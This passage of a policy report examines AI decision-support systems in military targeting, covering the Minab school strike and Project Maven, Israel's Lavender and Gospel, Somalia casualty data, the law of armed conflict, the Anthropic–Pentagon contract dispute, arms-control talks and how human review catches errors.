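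These warnings apparently concerned the age of the data, not the school. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school, and both accounts could be true. The alerts still showed commanders that someone needed to look at the target again, which would probably have revealed the playground.

Bloomberg's investigation in September again linked the software to the attack. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare a proposed target list from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

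David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, and it is consistent with Bloomberg's account, because a commander can make the final decision based only on a wrong entry and a recommendation drawn from it.

The Pentagon has still not published its inquiry. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM has held it since. Cohen reports that the military also failed to order the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections,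 which have now passed. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

The delay can also affect later strikes. Cohen's sources say CENTCOM "locked down" interviews with people involved in the attack, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from them.

### Which failures does the evidence support?

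Bad data is the best-supported cause. Every detailed account mentions it, and satellite images confirm that the building's use had changed years before. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area were all there by then, so if that date is right, a careful reviewer could have spotted the school even in the old pictures.

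The evidence that commanders ignored warnings is also fairly strong. It comes from unnamed sources speaking to one news organisation, but it is specific, and the Pentagon hasn't publicly rebutted it. If commanders did ignore warnings, that matters more than the age of the data, because every large target database contains old entries and the alerts existed so that staff could find them before a strike.

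Analysts' lack of time before the attack contributed. The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA staff at CENTCOM. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, but the school was a fixed building on a list prepared in advance, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. A commander could have reduced the pressure on analysts by postponing strikes on entries that nobody had refreshed.

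Good evidence shows that too few staff were working to prevent civilian harm, but there is less evidence that more staff would have saved the school. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned about 200 people to it. They were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked before an operation, and to update the no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. According to ProPublica, about 90 percent of that effort was gone by March 2026. CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one, and the command refilled only a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign.

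Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that those who remain aren't allowed to investigate the Minab strike. Wes Bryant, a former official at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on the no-strike list.

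Supporters of the cuts could argue that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight might make commanders hesitate. They could add that the school remained in the database even when the centre was fully staffed. Bryant himself says that people at the Pentagon knew at the time that the no-strike list was out of date. A larger team might not have reached this building in time.

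But the civilian-harm specialists would have started from a map of the town and looked for schools, while everyone else in the process started from a target file and checked whether it was still valid. As with Skitka's pairs of students, adding another reviewer helps little if that reviewer relies on the same information or assumes that someone else has checked it.

Misplaced trust in software is the explanation with the weakest support so far. It rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and officials had earlier played down the role of AI. The military could also have made the same mistake without Maven. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to pick a target in Belgrade, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people. Military planners had assumed the agency had verified the site.

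Even so, a ranked recommendation could have made that kind of assumption more likely. A database entry that nobody has touched for years looks old, but it looks recently checked when it appears at the top of a new list with exact coordinates. To find out whether this happened, investigators would have to ask the reviewers what they thought a Maven recommendation meant and check which files they opened before approving it. The unpublished interviews may contain some of the answers.

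### What Central Command changed

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones:

- Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anything inconsistent.
- It helps analysts to judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use.
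- Analysts receive more open-source information, such as public signs of civilian activity near a target.
- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

The first three changes could have helped in Minab, where the school was easy to find online. Software can compare thousands of entries with public maps and websites every night, which no team of analysts could do. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for people to examine.

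However, Maven can't correct the official databases. If an analyst confirms that a building is a clinic but nobody changes the record, the wrong label may come back the next time someone builds a target list. The new flags also have the same weakness as the old alerts if commanders can bypass them, and the reports don't say whether a flag now blocks a strike until someone resolves it.

An AI check may also repeat the error it is supposed to catch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly labelled a primary school in Iran a military site 69 to 72 percent of the time in simulations by the testing company Vals AI. A simulation can't show what Maven did in February, and the seriousness of the error depends heavily on the information the model received. If its file contained only the old military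 label, the model mainly failed to flag a bad source. The failure is much more serious if the file also showed a playground. CENTCOM would need to know how its own system handles such cases before relying on it as a safeguard.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In Minab, reviewers failed to stop an attack on a fixed site with an old label. One of the AI systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza raises a different problem because it scored people.

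The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 in a single day during the fighting of 2021. Israeli forces attacked about half of those.

Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The main account of it is an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of fighting.

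According to these officers, the military approved Lavender for wide use about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that about 90 percent were people linked to Hamas. After that, an officer didn't need to examine the underlying evidence before approving a target. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each and reviewed dozens a day. Officers mainly checked that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

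The only mistake a 20-second check of that kind can catch is that the system has marked a woman. It won't reveal that a marked man is a police officer or has been given a militant's old phone. One source said that the people who trained Lavender had included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives, so errors of this sort were predictable. If the account is accurate, the review was nominal, because the officers had neither the time nor the information to find most of the errors.

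A 10 percent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That isn't the number Israel attacked by mistake, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 were ever the target of a strike. The rate came from one sample and depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas. It would have been higher under a stricter definition of a fighter.

The officers also described how software estimated the danger to civilians. If the military thought that half the people in a neighbourhood had left, the program would count five people in a house that normally held ten. This could be reasonable as an average across the area but badly wrong for a house where relatives had taken shelter. The officers said that the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times later found an order from the first day of the war that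 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The order supports part of the officers' account, and its limit was a human decision that better software wouldn't have changed.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and Israel's own rules.

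The first part of this denial is hard to accept. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described using machine learning in the 2021 fighting to find previously unknown Hamas members. The claim about independent examination is harder to assess, since rules can require a check that officers under pressure don't carry out. Records of how long officers had each file open and which sources they consulted could settle much of the dispute, but Israel hasn't released them.

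### Somalia before and after Maven

The accounts from Minab and Gaza concern particular strikes and practices, while Airwars has tried to measure what happened to civilians across a whole campaign. Shabibi's study draws on journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven to date the arrival of Maven's computer vision at an airbase in Somalia to December 2017. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

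| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The number of strikes that harmed civilians was small, roughly nine before and a little over 30 after, so the rise in their share of all strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be due to chance.

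A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes. In early 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules requiring commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

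The timing suggests that the new rules had more to do with the number of strikes than Maven did. *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* cites Amnesty's research, which counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined. That was over about nine months, or roughly 45 strikes a year. In 2018, with Maven in place, there were 47. The surge therefore began before Maven arrived. Maven may have helped to sustain it, and Shabibi reasonably notes that the project aimed in part to find more targets faster.

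The counts are uncertain. Airwars collects reports from local people and media as well as official statements, so its figures could rise if reporting improved. The official figures are less believable. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had admitted to only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Airwars thought the true number of deaths could be up to 6,800 percent higher.

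*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026, in the version The Intercept published) is an accurate headline, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the deaths. The article acknowledges the other causes and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. The data support that conclusion, and would also be consistent with a system that made each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made strikes more dangerous.

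### Could AI make strikes more precise?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". There is a reasonable argument for this, since people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than an hour and killed 42 people, after several human and technical errors led its crew to mistake the building for a Taliban target. Software that combines many sources might flag that a building appears on a list of hospitals, and it doesn't get tired. It could also do routine sorting, which would give analysts more time to examine doubtful cases.

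Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, supports the military use of AI but doubts that it will remove such errors. He told The Washington Post that the biggest challenge is supplying a model with current and accurate data, and that a faster war needs checks to catch mistakes. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. In 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. If that is still true, there may be too few analysts to use the time that AI saves.

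According to Manson, the first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Today's models are much better, but detecting a vehicle doesn't show whose it is. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding that the people inside were a threat.

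To test the defenders' case, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI and what it contributed, because a system that only sharpened an image shouldn't get the same credit or blame as one that put the target on the list. Researchers would also need to compare those strikes with others against similar targets, under the same rules and in the same period. The Somalia study couldn't make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses when it has used AI.

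They would also need to count total harm as well as harm per strike. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a week and 4 percent hit the wrong place. With AI, it carries out 400 a week and 2 percent hit the wrong place. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong strikes has doubled from four to eight a week. A commander could argue that the extra strikes shorten the war and save lives overall. That may be true in some wars, but it would need its own evidence.

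Records of which recommendations reviewers rejected would be just as useful. If officers rejected 5 percent of recommendations and later evidence showed that most of the rejected ones were wrong, the review was catching errors. If they rejected almost none, the error rate among approved targets would show whether the software was very good or the review was very weak.

Some of the necessary information is becoming harder to get. AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Zhang reports that the Pentagon also stopped developing a database that would have helped track incidents in which US forces harmed civilians.

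But the Pentagon can still assess individual strikes when it has to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report, required by Congress, in which the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. If Congress also required each entry to state whether software recommended the target and how long people spent reviewing it, outsiders could begin to check the claims on both sides.

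## What do law and policy require of the human in military decisions?

Records of what reviewers saw before a strike would also help lawyers, because the legality of an attack depends largely on what the people responsible knew, or should have found out, at the time. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core rules as binding customary law. The protocol's rules on attacks apply to the people who plan, approve or carry them out, so a commander can't transfer a legal duty to the software that recommended the target.

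Three duties matter most for decision support:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian buildings.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precautions:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

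Lawyers apply these duties by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a reasonable decision as one that a trained and competent commander would make in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. An early example is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by how the situation had looked to him.

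Ignorance only partly excuses a commander, however. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the standard of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who dismisses a warning that a file is out of date could fail this test even if they sincerely believed the target was military.

Neither a wrong recommendation nor a human signature is therefore enough to determine whether a strike was lawful. For the strike on the school in Minab, lawfulness depends largely on what reviewers could feasibly have checked. In November, almost nine months after the strike, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still examining the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

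### How software changes each duty

Distinction requires a decision about a particular person or building at a particular time. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and anyone whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, stresses that this judgement depends on what the person is doing. A system that scores people on their phone records and contacts measures their resemblance to known fighters rather than their conduct.

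Even an accurate system can flag mostly civilians. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people in a district are fighters, and the software correctly flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 190 fighters and 490 civilians, so only 28 percent of the people it flags are fighters. The law sets no minimum percentage, but it is hard to see how a reasonable commander who knew these figures could attack someone because of the flag alone.

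Proportionality requires the commander to weigh two different kinds of thing, the expected harm to civilians and the value of the target. Software can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but someone still has to decide whether the target is worth those deaths. Dorsey worries that this decision will be reduced to numbers. Some armed forces already use a non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below it, a strike can go ahead without approval from a higher level. The cutoff is a reasonable way to decide who must approve a strike, but it can't settle whether the strike is lawful, because the number of deaths that would be excessive depends on the value of the target.

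A single estimate can also leave out the worst outcome. Suppose a house has a 90 percent chance of holding two civilians and a 10 percent chance of holding 32, because relatives sometimes shelter there. The average is five (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32). The strike would pass a cutoff of ten, although it has a one in ten chance of killing 32 people. A commander who saw both possibilities might wait an hour or send a drone to look.

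Dorsey also describes anchoring bias, in which the first figure people hear pulls their later judgements toward it. If the software estimates five deaths and a new report mentions a family arriving, the commander may adjust the figure slightly when a new estimate is needed. These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but a commander without an estimate still has to guess how many people will die. Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

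Speed matters most for the duty of precaution. The law requires "feasible" checks, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chooses a faster way of fighting can't then use lack of time to excuse skipping checks. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law rather than a court's. It is most convincing for planned strikes on fixed targets, where the attacker controls the timing, and less convincing when a force has to respond to incoming missiles before they hit.

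Faster software may also add to what the law requires. If a program can check a whole target list against public maps of schools in a few minutes, that check has become feasible, and a commander would need a good reason to skip it.

To meet any of these duties, commanders must be able to anticipate how a system will perform where they are using it. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. It wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards. Depending on how states defined "basis", such a moratorium might also rule out some tools that make strikes safer. But the concern about the human role is serious. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examined Israel's reported use of these systems and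 concluded that they could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

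The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials have said in UN talks that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the target and the surroundings, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander might exercise it by deciding where a weapon may search, for how long and for what kind of target. The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons and doesn't always require a human in the loop.

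Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must test them under realistic conditions and give operators controls they can readily understand. Some systems, such as supervised guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, don't need the senior review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

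The directive covers decision support only when it is part of a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon that detects possible targets and points them out to its operator has to meet the requirements, but software that does the same thing in a planning office generally doesn't. If a pilot bombs a building that Maven ranked, the directive doesn't govern how Maven produced the ranking. No senior official has to approve the software under the directive's review process, though the planners still have to follow the law of armed conflict and the military's targeting procedures, and the Pentagon has general principles for the use of AI.

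In 2026 American policy emphasised speed. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and that in June President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt it faster. A new version of the directive had apparently not appeared by late July, when Just Security published an argument that the directive's definitions need updating. Earlier laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive and about the autonomous weapons it approves, but they don't set a minimum role for the human in conventional strikes.

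Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it wouldn't apply to defences that must react immediately.

Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on the operator's own vehicle. But one Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each check with Lavender, four times as long, and those checks were still a formality. A minimum time helps only if the person has something useful to check. ARI's other main proposal would go further by requiring suppliers to document how an AI system was tested, what data it was trained on and how it is known to fail before the Pentagon buys it. If this applied to decision support, commanders would at least know when to be suspicious.

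### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute of the year over human control began with a contract. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence, based on a later court opinion:

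1. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th.
3. On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
4. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

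Anthropic held that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and Trump also accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

The difference between the two contract terms mattered even if the Pentagon had no immediate plan for a weapon controlled by Claude. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, so "any lawful use" could include them. The Pentagon can also change its directive, whereas a contractual ban would have lasted until both sides agreed to drop it. A supporter of the Pentagon's position could object that elected governments and their officials should decide how armed forces fight, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto.

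The courts have divided over Hegseth's designations of Anthropic as a risk under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it.

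On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies blacklisting.

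Both opinions address a real military need, because a commander has to know whether software will work in the middle of an operation and can plan around a restriction more easily if the supplier states it in advance. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The litigation concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither outcome would settle how much human judgement a strike requires.

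### What a line at autonomy leaves out

Two days after Anthropic's refusal, the United States began bombing Iran. Claude was still part of Maven, and Human Rights Watch cites reports that the two helped choose munitions as well as targets. People approved the strikes, so a ban on lethal autonomous warfare didn't prevent this use.

Villar argues that such a line makes the presence of an approving human look like the main safeguard when it may not be one. She distinguishes human control, the power to intervene, from human judgement, the ability to assess whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances. An officer with an approve button has control, but may lack the context needed for judgement if the software presents only a finished target. Villar does not object to software that displays information and leaves people to work out what is a lawful target.

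Her distinction is useful, but she overstates it by suggesting that a recommended target necessarily deprives the officer of context. That depends on the system's design and the time available. An officer who can open the original images, call an analyst and delay the strike may judge a recommended target as well as one a colleague proposed. Villar also describes the use of decision support as an attempt to make controversial weapons look legitimate. Armed forces have a simpler motive, since they collect far more data than their analysts can read.

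A company also has a practical reason to draw its line at autonomy. It can write a contract that forbids a weapon from firing without human approval, but it would struggle to find out how long an officer on a classified network spent reading a file. The line can therefore be useful, as long as nobody assumes that every use with human approval is safe.

### International talks

Since 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their working description of these weapons is close to the Pentagon's definition, so it also excludes most decision support.

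*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two technologies. Decision-support systems affect several phases of targeting, while autonomous weapons operate only when a force carries out the mission. However, a decision-support system's mistakes cause harm only if people act on them.

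They set out three options for governments: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach to it. They consider all three justifiable and recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process. The argument for a separate process is that the main danger differs. Negotiators on autonomous weapons concentrate on whether users can foresee and control what a weapon will do, whereas with decision support people may rely on the machine for legal judgements they should make themselves. Adding decision support to the stalled talks could also delay both subjects. But a new process would need its own diplomats, money and political support, and the same governments could obstruct it.

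Some existing commitments do apply to decision support. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that covers military AI in general. It isn't legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to train users to reduce the risk of automation bias. Human Rights Watch criticises the declaration and similar statements for using abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have.

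The UN General Assembly broadened the discussion by arranging informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, where governments and outside groups could raise decision support without first classifying it as a weapon. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked states to disclose how they use AI in attacks and to work out how the duty of precaution applies. The exchanges were informal, a way to set an agenda rather than create binding rules.

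The talks on autonomous weapons reached a weak decision in November. In September, 128 countries had agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). At the treaty's review conference two months later, most governments wanted to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign group's count of supporters halfway through the week. On the third day, the ICRC urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

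The conference works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By the early hours of Saturday, the protocol had become "an instrument", with its legal force left open. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. At about 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was removed.

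Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, describes the result as a pledge to develop new rules within two years, weakened by Russia's opposition. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls it a failure and also blames the United States for diluting earlier drafts. Both descriptions fit the text, because governments have committed to more work but Russia or the United States can still stop it from producing binding rules. Even the original proposal concerned autonomous weapons, so it would probably have had little effect on decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender.

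### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes the kind of oversight duty that military decision support lacks. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

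But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to a police force and an army, the Act can apply to the police force's use but not the army's. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. After the November conference, the exemption leaves European armed forces with general rules that governments wrote before this software existed.

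Most of the Act's requirements also don't apply directly to AI in products that the EU's aviation safety regulation covers, such as certified aircraft equipment. The European Commission must instead take them into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA's draft specifications are part of that work. An airline that uses AI to screen job applicants, however, has to follow the Act like any other employer.

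### Does control require a person at the moment of decision?

Campaigners popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, but governments have never agreed on what it means. The main dispute is whether a person must judge each attack as it happens, or whether people can exercise control beforehand by testing a system and limiting what it may do.

The argument for having a person decide at the time of an attack is that facts change quickly and nobody can program a weapon for every change. Villar points out that anyone who approves a type of target in advance is making a general decision, while the law may require a judgement about particular circumstances. A truck carrying ammunition may be a lawful target on an empty road, but attacking it ten minutes later outside a clinic could be disproportionate.

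The opposing argument is that people already make lawful decisions in advance. A commander who launches a cruise missile may have no further say over it for an hour. Limits on area and time can keep the risk low. Suppose a weapon searches for radars in a stretch of desert that a civilian vehicle enters once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters during the search is:

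chance = 1 − e^(−hours / 10)

The chance is about 3 percent for a 20-minute search and about 45 percent for a six-hour search. The commander can control much of the danger by choosing the shorter search, without watching the weapon throughout. In a town, where vehicles might arrive every few seconds, no search long enough to be useful would avoid them.

Testing can also reveal errors that a person approving one attack would miss, because testers can run thousands of cases and count the failures. But the results hold only for conditions similar to those tested. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly in the different landscapes of Germany or Russia. It also notes that the military case for autonomy is strongest where the enemy jams communications. But jamming also prevents anyone from calling the weapon back if the tests did not predict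 how it behaves.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would accept other autonomous weapons under human supervision, with limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of use. The American directive relies on similar limits. The two sides disagree most over whether weapons may select people as targets and whether the limits should be legally binding.

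Requiring a person to be present at the moment of decision changes very little for decision support, because a person is already there. An officer who approves a target's name after 20 seconds would satisfy such a rule. A limit set in advance, such as a ban on striking any building whose file was last updated more than six months ago, could protect more people than that officer's approval if commanders couldn't bypass it.

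## What makes human review catch errors?

A limit set in advance can screen out some bad recommendations, but people have to find the rest, and they need time to do it. Consider a hypothetical headquarters where twenty reviewers each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, one reviewer can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If it makes 5,000, that falls to less than three minutes.

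Suppose also that 1 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. Five errors get through. If a second person reviews every file and independently catches half of the remaining errors, the number falls to 2.5 on average. If that person relies on the same faulty record and misses the same errors, it stays at five. In general:

errors that pass = recommendations × error rate × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

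Here c₁ is the share of errors the first reviewer catches, and c₂ is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. Even an excellent second reviewer can have a c₂ of zero if the file lacks the evidence that would expose those errors.

A second review also takes time. If the same twenty people have to review every file twice, each review lasts 7.2 minutes, and hurried reviewers will probably catch less. If one long review catches half the errors, two short independent reviews will still catch more as long as each catches over about 29 percent, because two reviews that each miss 71 percent of errors would both miss only about half of them (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

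The larger of these volumes is realistic. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Project Maven's own figure for its pace is up to 5,000 targets a day, and that intelligence officials want to use it to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that hourly rate, the invented headquarters would have 72 seconds for each decision.

### Judging before seeing the advice

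One way to make review more effective is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the software's. For example, an analyst might look at recent images of a building and write down what it seems to be used for before learning that the software has labelled it an arms depot. Any disagreement is then obvious, and the analyst has to resolve it.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of delaying AI advice with 199 people who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked for the person's decision first, another made them wait for the advice, and a third gave advice only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a unit that chose its software based on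 users' ratings might reject the safer version.

Greater independence can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

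The main drawback of a full judgement made without the software is that it takes about as long as doing the work by hand. A headquarters could require one only for the most dangerous strikes and a random sample of the others.

### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers can use an aid's stated confidence to decide where to spend their time. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its confidence updated as conditions changed, and they stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

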